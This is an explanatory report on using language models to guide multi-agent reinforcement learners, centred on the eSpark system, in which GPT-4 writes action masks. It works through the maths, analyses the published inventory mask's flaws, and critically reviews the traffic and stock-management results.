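# Language models as guides for multi-agent reinforcement learning: pruning actions, and the biases that learners may inherit

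## Teams of learning agents and why language models are asked to guide them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as the traffic lights of a city district or the stock managers of a chain of warehouses, learn at once in the same environment. Such teams learn slowly and often settle on poor strategies. In recent years researchers have tried to help them with large language models, which have general knowledge from the text they were trained on. In this report, "learners" are the agents that learn from reward, and the "guide" is the language model that shapes their training.

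### The cooperative Markov game

Researchers usually model a team of learning agents as a Markov game. *Knowing What Not to Do* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines this game by seven items: the number of agents N, the set of possible states S, the observations O, the joint actions A, the transition probabilities P, the reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The paper also introduced eSpark, a system in which a language model writes rules for excluding actions.

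Traffic lights show how the parts fit together. The state is the position of every car in the district. Each light is an agent and observes only part of the state, say the queues at its own junction. It then draws an action (which road gets green) from its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. The actions that all the lights take at one step make up the joint action. The state and the joint action together determine the reward, perhaps the total waiting time with a minus sign in front, and the probabilities of the next state. In a cooperative game every agent receives this same reward, and the team's aim is to maximise its expected discounted sum:

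J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π stands for the policies of all the agents together, sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the joint action. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

Because each agent sees only part of the state, remembering what it saw before can also help. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines policies over an agent's whole history of observations and actions, and notes that a policy based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse. Using the whole history greatly increases the number of possible policies. For four agents with four actions, five possible observations and ten steps of history, Amato counts about 10 to the power of 23.5 million possible joint policies.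 That is too many to search exhaustively, so practical methods look for a good policy that may not be the best one.

### How joint actions multiply

Even a single step offers too many combinations of actions to try. Ten agents with eight actions each have 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, joint actions in every state, and adding an eleventh agent multiplies that number by eight. A simulator running a thousand trials a second would need more than twelve days to try each of those 1.07 billion joint actions once in one state. Some of the experiments by Liu and colleagues involve more than 500 agents. With eight actions each, 500 agents would have a number of joint actions 452 digits long.

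Letting each agent choose for itself shortens the list at once. Ten agents then have 80 individual options to evaluate between them, eight each. But the outcome still depends on what everybody does, and the other agents are changing their behaviour too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in a formula for the environment as agent i experiences it:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ)

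The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and the product runs over those agents' policies πⱼ. Whenever a teammate updates its policy, the left-hand side changes, so what agent i has learned about the effect of its action may no longer hold. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It does not arise for a single learner in a fixed environment, and the standard proofs that learning converges assume a fixed environment.

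### Who earned the reward

The shared reward creates its own difficulty. Suppose two robots, A and B, move boxes to a depot, and both receive one point for every box that arrives. A has learned to carry boxes, but B stands still. When A delivers a box, B also receives a point despite not helping.

In the simplest learning rule, an agent raises the probability of what it just did in proportion to the reward that followed. B was idling when the team earned the point, so B's update makes idling more likely. If carrying is better for the team, B should eventually learn to carry, because two working robots deliver more boxes than one. But the difference is hard to detect because A's results also vary from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to B. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this noise becomes severe when many agents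 are exploring at once. The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out how much each agent, or each step, contributed to a shared reward.

B may even have a reason to stay idle. When it first tries to carry, it is clumsy and blocks the doorway, so A delivers less and the reward for both falls. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise explains that once one agent has a useful policy, exploration by the second tends to disturb it, so the second learns to do nothing.

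Teams of language models show a similar pattern. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models to solve mathematics problems, with one writing out reasoning and the other giving the final answer. In some pairings, the second model did better alone than with the first model's reasoning. A shared reward would still have given both models equal credit.

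### The standard answers

One remedy is to ask what would have happened otherwise. A difference reward takes the team's reward and subtracts the reward the team would have received had one agent done some default action instead. With standing still as the default, idle B earns 1 − 1 = 0 and A earns 1 − 0 = 1. Computing this takes an extra simulation for every agent, and someone has to pick the default. Foerster and colleagues avoided both requirements in their method COMA. They trained a critic, a network Q that estimates how much reward will follow from a joint action u in state s, and scored agent a's action uᵃ by

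Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The sum runs over every action u′ that agent a could have taken, each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy given its history τᵃ, with the other agents' actions u⁻ᵃ held fixed. If B idles half the time, and the critic's estimate is one box when B idles and two when it carries, the average is 1.5, so idling scores −0.5 and carrying +0.5. According to Amato, newer methods tend to outperform COMA and few people still use it, though the idea of a counterfactual comparison has lasted. Work on the default action also continues, for example in *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026).

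Value decomposition splits the critic's estimate into one part per agent. Sunehag and colleagues added the parts up. *QMIX* (Rashid and colleagues, 2018) combines them more flexibly with a mixing network, under the restriction that raising any agent's own value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices form the best joint action by the network's estimate. Because of this restriction, QMIX may be unable to represent the true values when the merit of one agent's action depends on what another does at the same moment.

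COMA and QMIX both use centralised training, in which agents learn from information about the whole team but each then acts on its own observations. MAPPO, another widely used method of this type, trains one critic on all the agents' information and discards the critic after training. Amato reports that centralised critics are often no better in practice than separate ones, and sometimes worse, because they are harder to train when the team is large.

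Independent learning drops the central critic, so each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment and learns from its own observations. The best-known version is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), which limits how much a policy changes in one update. Once the probability of an action has changed by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, the agent gains nothing from changing it further in the same direction. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. On one hard map it won 80% of its games, compared with a published figure of zero for MAPPO, and on another it won 60%, compared with about 9% for MAPPO. Later comparisons found a smaller gap, and Amato now says the two methods typically perform alike. He adds that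 most versions of IPPO use a single network for all the agents, which is, strictly speaking, a little centralisation. IPPO remains attractive for very large teams, and Liu and colleagues chose to combine it with a language model.

### A coordination game that gets harder with every agent

To show why such learners might need help, Liu and colleagues constructed a small game with N agents and one state. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. If all of them choose 1, the team earns r₁. If only m of them do, with m smaller than N, the team loses m times r₂. Both r₁ and r₂ are positive. If all of them choose 0, the reward is zero.

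The best joint action is plainly for everyone to choose 1. Now let all the agents share one policy with a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing 1. All N choose 1 together with probability θᴺ. On average Nθ of them choose 1, so a penalty of r₂ for each would cost Nθr₂. That sum wrongly includes the case in which all N choose 1 and no penalty is due, a case that contributes NθᴺR to it, with R = r₂. Adding this amount back gives the expected reward:

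J(θ) = θᴺr₁ − Nθr₂ + Nθᴺr₂ = θᴺ(r₁ + Nr₂) − Nθr₂

A learner that follows the gradient moves θ in whichever direction increases J. The derivative is

dJ/dθ = Nθᴺ⁻¹(r₁ + Nr₂) − Nr₂

and it is zero at exactly one positive value of θ, the threshold

c = (r₂ / (r₁ + Nr₂))^(1/(N−1))

Below c the derivative is negative. The team chooses 1 less and less often and ends at θ = 0 with a reward of zero. Above c it climbs to θ = 1 and earns r₁. If the starting value of θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of ending at the best policy is the share of the interval above the threshold:

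p = 1 − (r₂ / (r₁ + Nr₂))^(1/(N−1))

With r₁ = r₂ = 1 the formula gives these values:

| Agents | Threshold c | Chance of reaching the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5% |

With ten agents, even raising the prize r₁ to a hundred times the penalty increases the chance from 23% to only about 41%.

The result assumes that all agents share one parameter, that its starting value is uniformly random, and that the gradient is exact. The second assumption matters a good deal because a new neural network tends to give its actions roughly equal probability, which would put θ near 0.5 at the start. If θ starts there and r₁ = r₂ = 1, two agents always succeed, since their threshold is 0.33, and any team of four or more always fails.

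Calculations that use the exact gradient overstate how well the agents learn, because real agents must estimate it from trials. If ten agents each choose 1 with even odds, they all choose it together in only one trial out of 1,024 on average. Until that happens, choosing 1 brings them only penalties.

Liu and colleagues use the game to argue that sharing a parameter makes exploration worse, but their derivation doesn't compare against a team without sharing. Giving each agent its own probability of choosing 1 leads to much the same trap. Agent i then gains from choosing 1 more often only if the product of its teammates' probabilities exceeds r₂/(r₁ + Nr₂). For ten agents with r₁ = r₂ = 1, the threshold is 1/11, while nine teammates who each choose 1 with probability 1/2 give a product of 1/512. The problem comes from the rewards, which penalize an agent for choosing 1 before its teammates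 do.

This kind of failure is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average result with teammates who are still choosing badly, and abandons it although it would be best with teammates who choose well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO is in principle prone to this failure, though the StarCraft maps on which IPPO did well do not seem to provoke it. QMIX also has trouble here, because its mixing network cannot express that choosing 1 helps or hurts depending on what the other agents choose.

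Using a language model is one of several ways to help agents coordinate. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) reports results from a selection game with a similar penalty for failures of coordination. The standard methods dropped to low success rates, while the paper's own method, which builds the links between different agents' actions into the policy, succeeded about 96% of the time without a language model.

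### What a language model can add

Liu and colleagues also described the game to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and it answered that all the agents should choose 1. The researchers take this as a sign that a language model can reason its way past a trap that catches learners. However, GPT-4 was given the reward rule in the prompt, while the learners had to discover it through trials. The test supports the more modest claim that a language model can turn a written description of an environment's rules into advice before the first trial. This is still useful because the people who build a training environment usually know a lot about its rules.

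Such advice is a prior, a preference among actions that exists before the learner has any experience of the task. An ordinary learner starts with almost no prior. At the start of training, a traffic light controller is as likely to give green to an empty road as to a full one, and it needs many trials to learn which is better. A language model trained on plenty of text about traffic can rule out giving green to the empty road immediately. Engineers have long written such rules by hand, but that requires an expert for every new task.

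A guide can influence learners in several ways. Action-space pruning uses a mask that marks each action as allowed (1) or excluded (0) for a given observation, so that learners spend no trials on excluded actions. A prior policy suggests actions or action probabilities, and training pulls the learner towards them. An override replaces the learner's chosen action with one chosen by the guide. The guide can also set the reward by writing its formula, adding extra reward along the way (reward shaping) or dividing the shared reward among the agents. People can also write a constraint in ordinary language, such as an instruction to keep clear of a certain area, which a language model translates into a limit on what the team may do.

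These channels differ in how freely the learner can ignore the language model's advice. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, object to designs in which a learner must follow the model's suggestions or receives them as part of its reward. They added the suggestions to the learner's observation instead, so that it could learn when to ignore them. On three tasks in BabyAI, a set of simple simulated rooms with written instructions, their learners reached a given level of performance up to nine times faster than without the suggestions. These learners acted alone. Learning when to trust a suggestion is harder in a team, because a bad suggestion and a teammate's mistake can produce the same low reward.

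A guide may also be wrong in a consistent direction. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that the names of actions alone bias which ones a language model explores. Learners guided by the model have an inherited bias if such a tendency persists in their behaviour. In the coordination game, a mask that excluded action 1 would hold the team at a reward of zero. While the mask stayed in place, the learners would never try action 1 and so could not discover the mistake.

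## eSpark: a language model writes the rules that exclude actions

In eSpark, GPT-4 writes masks as short Python functions, which Liu and colleagues call exploration functions. The simulator applies the masks at every training step, and the learners themselves choose among the remaining actions. A mistake in a function therefore recurs at every step where the function applies. The journal version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

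The researchers tested eSpark on traffic lights and on stock management, and the example mask in their paper comes from the stock task. This task runs in MABIM, a simulator that several of them introduced in *A Versatile Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Inventory Management* (2023). Each product in each warehouse has its own agent, which decides at every step how much to reorder. The action sets the order as a multiple of the product's recent mean demand, so an action of 2 orders twice the mean. Warehouses can form a chain in which each one orders from the next one up. With 500 products and three warehouses, there are 1,500 agents.

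The reward is the profit on sales minus the costs of placing orders, holding stock, failing to meet demand and ordering more than the warehouse can take in. When deliveries exceed the free space, the warehouse accepts the same fraction of every product's delivery, so an oversized order for one product can keep out others that customers want.

### Ten rounds of writing, training and selection

One round of eSpark has six steps:

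1. The researchers give GPT-4 a description of the task, together with code that defines the states, transitions and rewards. The prompt asks for a function that masks actions no sensible agent would be likely to choose.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate masks.
3. A second GPT-4 call checks each candidate against the same description. If it reports a fault, GPT-4 rewrites the function.
4. IPPO trains 16 policies, one under each mask.
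5. eSpark compares the rewards of the 16 policies, averaged over the last few checkpoints, and keeps the best policy and its mask.
6. GPT-4 receives the winning mask and a summary of how each part of the reward developed during training. It names problems and proposes improvements, which feed into the next 16 masks.

From the second round on, all 16 policies start as copies of the previous winner, which Liu and colleagues call retention training. GPT-4 wrote the new masks in response to that policy's results, so they may not suit a different policy. After ten rounds, eSpark returns the last round's best policy, without a mask.

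A complete run trains 160 policies and uses about three million tokens (word fragments) of GPT-4 text on the inventory task. The researchers chose 16 candidates because that number guaranteed that at least one function in the first batch would run, which suggests that GPT-4's early attempts often failed. They adapted their prompts from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward formulas. Some of Eureka's advice remains in the prompts, such as a recommendation to adjust the "temperature" of a mask component, which has little meaning for a list of ones and zeros.

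The checking call looks for misused variables and faulty logic, and its reply must begin with a fixed sentence stating whether the code passes. If a function fails, the next prompt presents the objections to GPT-4 as experts' comments. But GPT-4 produced those comments itself, using the same description it was given to write the rule. If a rule rests on a mistaken assumption about stock management, GPT-4 may well repeat that assumption when it checks the rule. The check also runs no trials, so it can't establish whether a correctly written rule earns more money.

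Selecting candidates by their results is the better protection. Suppose each of GPT-4's masks independently has a 30% chance of containing a particular harmful mistake. The chance that all 16 candidates contain it is then about four in a billion, and a policy trained under a mask without it has a good chance of being selected. But if GPT-4 makes the same harmful assumption in every mask, selection can't remove it, because it affects all 16 policies. Comparing them with a seventeenth policy, trained without a mask, could expose the shared error, but the published algorithm doesn't include one.

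Selection also applies to whole functions. A mask may win because one rule raises the reward a lot, even if another lowers it slightly. The harmful rule then stays in the code that GPT-4 reads before it writes the next batch. This is the credit assignment problem again, with rules in place of agents. The summary of the separate costs helps a little because it shows which costs are high, but it doesn't show which lines of code cause them.

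### The masked policy

Let E(o, a) be the mask's value for action a and observation o. A learner with policy π then draws its action from the masked policy

π_E(a | o) = π(a | o) E(o, a) / Σ π(a′ | o) E(o, a′)

where the sum runs over all the learner's actions a′. The numerator sets the probability of each excluded action to zero, and the denominator scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. Take a traffic light that can give green to three roads with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a mask that excludes the third road because it is empty. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, so the masked policy is (0.625, 0.375, 0). The mask leaves the ratio between the first two roads, five to three, unchanged.

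If the mask excludes every action to which the policy gives any probability, the formula's denominator is zero, so eSpark ignores the mask and uses π unchanged. This fallback matters for both the paper's main theoretical claim and the published mask.

### What Proposition 1 proves, and where it fails for teams

Liu and colleagues support pruning with a two-part proposition. They first state that a masked policy is still a policy, so a mask can only narrow the set of policies to search, and narrows it strictly if it excludes at least one action for some observation. They also state that for every joint policy, there is a mask of this kind under which the team earns at least as much as before.

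The proof of the second part uses the advantage A(s, a) of a joint action. This is the total reward that the team can expect after taking the action in state s, minus the total it can expect on average under its policy. Let V(s) be that average, let V_E(s) be the average under the masked policy, and let E(s, a) be 1 only if the mask allows every agent's part of the joint action. Then

V_E(s) − V(s) = − Σ (1 − E(s, a)) π(a | s) A(s, a) / Σ E(s, a) π(a | s)

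The sum in the numerator covers only the excluded actions. The mask helps if their advantages, weighted by how often the policy chooses them, add up to a negative number.

Suppose the three green phases of a traffic light give rewards of 10, 6 and 1, and the light selects them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 7, so the advantages are +3, −1 and −6. Excluding the third phase raises the average by 0.2 × 6 / 0.8 = 1.5, to 8.5. Excluding the first phase instead lowers the average by 0.5 × 3 / 0.5 = 3, to 4.

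The published proof has two imprecise steps, but neither invalidates it. First, the formula is exact only for single-step decisions. In a longer game, it gives the effect of masking for one step and then returning to the old policy, but a standard result on policy improvement still guarantees that the masked policy is no worse if the condition holds in every state. Second, Liu and colleagues argue that some action must have an advantage of zero or less because the advantages of all actions add up to zero. In the traffic example, they add up to −4. Their average weighted by the policy is zero, which is enough for the argument.

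The proof's step from a poor joint action to a mask is a more serious problem. A mask excludes actions of individual agents, so excluding action 0 for one agent removes every joint action in which that agent plays 0, including the good ones. Because all the agents use the same mask, agents with the same observation lose the same actions.

In a simple example, two agents with identical observations each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. If both choose at random with even odds, their choices differ half the time and the team earns 0.5 on average.

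| Mask | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No mask | 0.5 |
| Excludes 0 for both agents | 0 |
| Excludes 1 for both agents | 0 |
| Excludes both actions for both agents, so the fallback applies | 0.5 |
| Excludes 0 for one agent and 1 for the other | 1 |

The last mask is the ideal one, but a function of the observation alone cannot express it, because both agents observe the same thing. Removing either action from both agents makes them always match and earn nothing. The advantage formula gives the same result. A mask that excludes 0 removes three joint actions, one with an advantage of −0.5 and two with +0.5, each with probability 1/4. Their weighted sum is +0.125, and dividing it by the remaining probability of 0.25 gives the team's loss, 0.5.

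The second part of the proposition holds here only because of the fallback. A mask that blocks every action counts as a mask that excludes something, but eSpark ignores it, so the team still earns 0.5, which satisfies "at least as much". The same mask is a counterexample to the first part, because it leaves the set of policies the same size. If we rule out masks that block every action, this counterexample no longer applies, but the second part is false.

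The proposition gives no reason to think that a language model will find a helpful mask when one exists. Its test of helpfulness is also short-sighted, because it compares a mask with the team's present policy. In the coordination game, a mask that forbids action 1 passes this test for ten agents who choose at random, because it helps them avoid the penalties. But the mask also rules out the best joint action.

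Liu and colleagues restrict eSpark to homogeneous agents, meaning agents of the same kind. For mixed teams, they suggest either giving each agent its own mask, which they consider impractical in large teams, or dividing the agents into roles. But the two agents in the small game are fully homogeneous, and that is not enough. eSpark's formal mask also requires that agents in the same situation should do the same thing. Two agents that manage similar products and compete for the last free space in a warehouse don't meet this condition if one should order and the other should wait.

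In practice, the masks can use more information than the formula allows. The inventory function receives the states of all the products and returns a separate row of ones and zeros for each product in each warehouse. GPT-4 could write a rule that allows an order for one product while blocking an order for its neighbour. Such a rule would bring information about the whole team into the training of otherwise independent learners. The mask is removed after training, and each learner then acts only on its own observation.

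### Reading the published inventory mask

Liu and colleagues reproduce the feedback from one round, GPT-4's diagnosis, and the mask before and after the resulting edit. Early in training, the policy made an average profit of 493,648 on sales. Excess deliveries cost it 596,131, placing orders 58,864, unmet demand 50,364 and holding stock 391, leaving a net loss of about 212,102.

GPT-4 identified the excess deliveries, by far the largest cost, and concluded that the warehouse was overstocked. It also wrote that the holding cost remained high throughout training and that the agent was keeping stock too long. But the holding cost was only 391, the smallest item in the account and less than 0.1% of the profit. Unmet demand cost almost 130 times as much, and GPT-4 left it out of its diagnosis. Both mistakes favour smaller orders, which can make unmet demand worse.

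The function starts by allowing every action. It then goes through each warehouse and each possible order size, and excludes actions under three conditions:

| Condition | Excluded actions |
|---|---|
| Stock plus new orders would exceed the warehouse's capacity if every product chose this order size | This order size, for all products |
| The order size is above 2 | Any order of more than twice the mean demand |
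| Less than 30% of the period has passed and the order size is below 0.5 | Ordering nothing, or less than half the mean demand |

Since the listing compares two versions of the function, the three conditions may not all have applied in the same round.

The capacity test evaluates each order size as if every product chose it. Suppose a warehouse has room for 100 units and holds 30 units each of products A and B, whose mean demand is 10 and 30 units per step. If both order their mean demand, the total is 100, and the mask allows it. If both order twice their mean demand, the total is 140, so the mask excludes that size for both. This also prevents A from ordering 20 units when B orders none, even though the total would be only 80.

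The test is cautious in one respect, because if the largest permitted order size fits when every agent chooses it, any mixture of smaller sizes fits too. But the calculation counts only the stock already in the warehouse, and orders in MABIM take time to arrive. Ignoring goods already on their way makes the test too lenient, while ignoring sales that will free up space before the new order arrives makes it too strict.

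The ban on orders above twice the mean demand applies to every product at every step, regardless of stock level or delivery time. This can rule out orders made under the (S, s) policy, a standard way of managing stock that Liu and colleagues use as a comparison. Under this policy, a manager waits until stock falls below a threshold s and then orders enough to bring it up to a higher level S. If that refill covers seven steps of demand, the order is seven times the mean and the mask excludes it. A learner under this mask therefore can't find out whether occasional large orders would earn more than frequent small ones.

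The ban on small orders has the opposite effect. The step counter in the code is part of the simulated warehouse's state, so the rule appears to cover the first 30% of each simulated period, not the first 30% of training. During that time, the order for every product must be at least half its mean demand, even if its shelf is full. Perhaps GPT-4 included the rule to ensure some stock at the start. For a product that begins with plenty, the rule creates the overstocking that the diagnosis identified as a problem.

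If all three conditions did apply together, they would also exclude every action when a warehouse is nearly full early in the period. The capacity test would exclude orders of half the mean demand or more, because none would fit, and the ban on small orders would exclude the rest. Under the formula, eSpark ignores a mask that blocks every action, so the learner could place even the largest order when the warehouse has the least room. Each rule sounds reasonable alone, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could easily miss the problem.

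The numbers 2, 0.5 and 0.3 turn GPT-4's guesses into fixed rules. Most people would agree with GPT-4 that very large orders are often wasteful, but they would allow for exceptions, which a line of code that compares the order size with 2 does not. That line applies to hundreds of products whose demand and delivery times GPT-4 had no chance to study one by one. Wang, Li and colleagues warn in *Language Model Adaption for Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Action Space* that this kind of mismatch, between what a model has absorbed from general text and the features of a particular environment, is unpredictable.

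Anybody who reads Python can find these faults in a few minutes, whereas an equivalent tendency inside a neural network would be much harder to find. A stock manager who objected to the limit of 2 could change it to 7 and run the training again. Reading the winning masks from all ten rounds would take an afternoon, but the algorithm does not require anyone to do so. Liu and colleagues had no experts in stock management or traffic available, so they generated all the feedback automatically from the rewards. They point out that ten rounds are few enough for experts to take part.

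### What the learners keep after the mask is gone

eSpark's finished policies run without masks, so no rule by GPT-4 restricts them directly. This is unusual. People who train a policy with SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a ready-made implementation of PPO with masks, must also evaluate it with special functions that take the masks into account. What happens to an excluded action when it becomes available again depends on whether training changed its probability in the meantime.

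A policy network gives each action a score z, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e to the power of the score. Training adjusts the scores. If the learner takes action a under a mask, the score of any action b changes in proportion to

∂ log π_E(a | o) / ∂z_b = 1[a = b] − π_E(b | o)

where 1[a = b] equals 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. The learner never takes an excluded action, and the masked policy gives it probability zero, so both terms vanish. The excluded action receives no gradient from that observation. The learner finds out nothing about it, good or bad.

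Suppose a learner starts with three actions whose scores are all 0, and the mask excludes the third. Training raises the first score to 1.5 and lowers the second to −1.5. With the mask, the learner takes the first action 95% of the time and the second 5%. Without the mask, the probabilities become 78.6%, 3.9% and 17.5%. The third action, which the learner has never tried, gets 17.5% only because its score is still 0.

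Even a perfect mask can leave the learners untrained. In the coordination game, GPT-4's correct advice would become a mask that excludes action 0. Every agent would play action 1 and the team would collect the full reward, but the gradient would always be zero because only one action is left. If ten agents started out choosing each action with equal probability, they would still do so after the mask is removed, and with a reward and penalty of 1 they would lose about five points per round.

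These calculations assume that the mask applies to the training update as well as to the choice of actions. CleanMARL, a collection of multi-agent learning programs, stores the available actions in its version of IPPO because the loss would otherwise be wrong. The eSpark paper defines the masked policy but doesn't specify which probabilities its update uses.

The difference could be large. PPO limits policy changes using the ratio between an action's new probability and the probability recorded when the learner took it. In the traffic example, the masked policy gave the first road a probability of 0.625. If the update computed the new probability without the mask, it would get 0.5, and the ratio would start at 0.8, already at the usual lower limit. Training would then raise the probability of successful allowed actions partly to close this artificial gap, which would lower the excluded action's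 probability even though the learner had never tried it.

An experiment with single learners shows how sharply performance can fall when masks are removed. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, most of which are invalid at any given moment. With the invalid actions masked, their largest network scored 45.6. When the researchers removed the masks from the trained agent, its score fell to −0.9. In a simpler dungeon task, scores fell from close to the maximum of 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The masks had always excluded invalid actions, so the networks had never needed to learn which actions were valid.

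eSpark's policies plainly did not collapse in this way, since they outperformed ordinary IPPO in tests without masks. There are several possible reasons. GPT-4's masks exclude actions that are possible but seem unwise, and taking one of them now and then costs less than repeatedly attempting the impossible. The masks also depend on the situation, so a learner that cannot place a large order when the warehouse is full may get to try one when it is half empty. And the masks change from round to round, which gives an action excluded in round three another chance in round four. Selection may have helped too, if eSpark scored the 16 policies with their masks off. The paper leaves this unclear. Its text limits masks to training, while its pseudocode writes each score as the result of a policy together with its mask.

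Zabounidis and colleagues were mainly interested in what goes wrong without masks, and their answer gives an argument in favour of eSpark. A network uses the same weights for every situation. When an agent tries to descend a staircase where there isn't one, training lowers the score of "descend" there, and the shared weights lower it elsewhere too, including at staircases that the agent has not yet reached. The researchers call this valid action suppression. For a simplified policy with n actions, all equally likely at the start, they proved that the probability of such an action a in an unvisited state s* obeys

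π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here K is the total reduction in the action's score at s* carried over from all training steps so far. The bound assumes that the action is worse than some valid alternative in every state the agent has visited, and that the network's representation of s* overlaps with those of the visited states. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 2.3% and is at most 0.04% once K reaches 4.

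In Craftax without masks, the probability of descending while standing on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed under 1% for more than 100 million frames. With masks, it remained above roughly 50%. Besides saving trials, a mask can therefore keep a learner from avoiding an action everywhere because it failed in some states. If large orders are disastrous when a warehouse is full but profitable when it is empty, a mask that excludes them only when it is full stops early disasters from teaching the learner to avoid them when it is empty.

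Shared weights could equally well spread a mistake. If a mask excluded large orders where they would work well and allowed them only where they do badly, the learner would see only bad results from large orders. The weights would carry the low score over to the situations where the mask prevented any trial, and the learner would still avoid large orders there after the mask was removed, a bias inherited from the mask. This is an extrapolation, because the bound covers invalid actions in training without masks, and Liu and colleagues did not test for such a bias. Their learners would have little protection against it, because the IPPO settings in the eSpark paper put the entropy bonus at zero. This bonus rewards keeping several actions likely, which sets a minimum below which suppression cannot push an action's probability.

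A mask also determines what data the team collects. Under the limit of twice the mean demand, the learners rarely see a warehouse after a bulk delivery, so their estimates of future reward are unreliable for such states. Learners at warehouses further down the chain also adapt to small, steady deliveries. If one product's learner began ordering in bulk after the mask was removed, it might do badly even if the team would earn more with every learner ordering in bulk. The reward summary that GPT-4 receives comes from the same restricted data. It can show that unmet demand is expensive, but it includes no trials of the large orders that might have met that demand.

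Retention training carries such habits forward, because every new policy starts from the weights of the last winning policy. Later masks can undo them by allowing the action again, as long as the learner still tries it often enough to discover that it earns a higher reward. The tenth round is the last, so no later mask can correct its exclusions, and the learners go straight from masked training to unmasked use. *CAMEL*, a method in which language models limit continuous actions, gradually reduces the learner's dependence on the mask during training. A final phase without masks would give eSpark's learners a similar chance to try the actions GPT-4 had excluded while they could still learn from the results.

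## What the eSpark experiments show about the language model's contribution

eSpark combines GPT-4's masks with two other features that could improve a team by themselves: each round continues from the best earlier policy, and each round keeps only the best of 16 candidates. Liu and colleagues compared the full system with ordinary IPPO and then removed parts of it. In stock management, most of the gain disappeared without GPT-4. In traffic control, nearly all of it remained.

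### Fifteen scenarios in two simulators

The stock experiments cover ten scenarios in MABIM and take customer demand from real orders. The scenarios use five warehouse setups, each with 100 products and again with 500. The setups are a single warehouse with normal capacity, chains of two and three warehouses, and single warehouses with half and a quarter of the normal capacity. The teams range from 100 to 1,500 agents.

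The traffic experiments use SUMO, an open-source road simulator, with five maps. Three are artificial networks of 16 or 25 junctions. The other two, Cologne8 and Ingolstadt21, reproduce parts of those German cities and have 8 and 21 junctions. Each simulation covers one hour, and each traffic light chooses one of eight green phases every 15 seconds. eSpark selects policies by the number of stopped vehicles, but the paper reports average delay, trip time and waiting time.

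Liu and colleagues ran eSpark three times in each scenario. On average, its profit was 34.4% higher than IPPO's, and its traffic measures were 9.9% better. With 500 products, the profit gain was 29.7%. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives the same three figures for the same number of scenarios.

eSpark beat IPPO in all 15 scenarios, but the margins differ widely. Profit rose by 73% in the three-warehouse chain with 100 products, and by only about 7% in each of the two small warehouses with 500. On the 16-junction grid, the average delay fell from 48.40 to 48.36 seconds. The standard deviations there are 0.45 seconds for IPPO and 0.32 for eSpark, so the difference could easily be chance. The stock results come without standard deviations, which makes the smaller gains hard to judge.

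### Where simpler methods did better

A large gain over IPPO means less if IPPO performed badly. In the single warehouse with 500 products and normal capacity, eSpark earned 4.47 million, 48% more than IPPO's 3.02 million. But the (S, s) restocking policy earned 4.44 million without a team of learning agents. In three of the ten stock scenarios, a hand-written stock rule earned more than eSpark.

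Liu and colleagues acknowledge one of these defeats when they write that eSpark beat every baseline in four of the five scenarios with 100 products. Their account of the traffic results is less careful. They state that eSpark outperformed both the centralised methods and the methods designed for traffic "to achieve the best performance". Yet on the artificial map Arterial 4×4, CoLight, a learning method for traffic lights, had an average delay of 820.67 seconds, compared with 854.22 for eSpark. On Ingolstadt21, eSpark came fourth among the seven methods in the main comparison:

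| Method on Ingolstadt21 | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| MPLight, a learning method for traffic lights | 196.74 |
| Fixed timer | 224.96 |
| MaxPressure, a hand-written rule | 228.64 |
| eSpark | 243.92 |
| CoLight | 296.47 |
| IPPO | 342.97 |
| MAPPO | 347.59 |

The fixed timer gives each of eight phases 30 seconds in an unchanging order, regardless of traffic. It also beat eSpark on trip time and waiting time. eSpark's 29% reduction in delay on this map is by far its largest in the traffic experiments, and it accounts for about three fifths of the average improvement in delay across the five maps. Much of the traffic result therefore comes from improving a team of agents that had learned to perform worse than the fixed timer.

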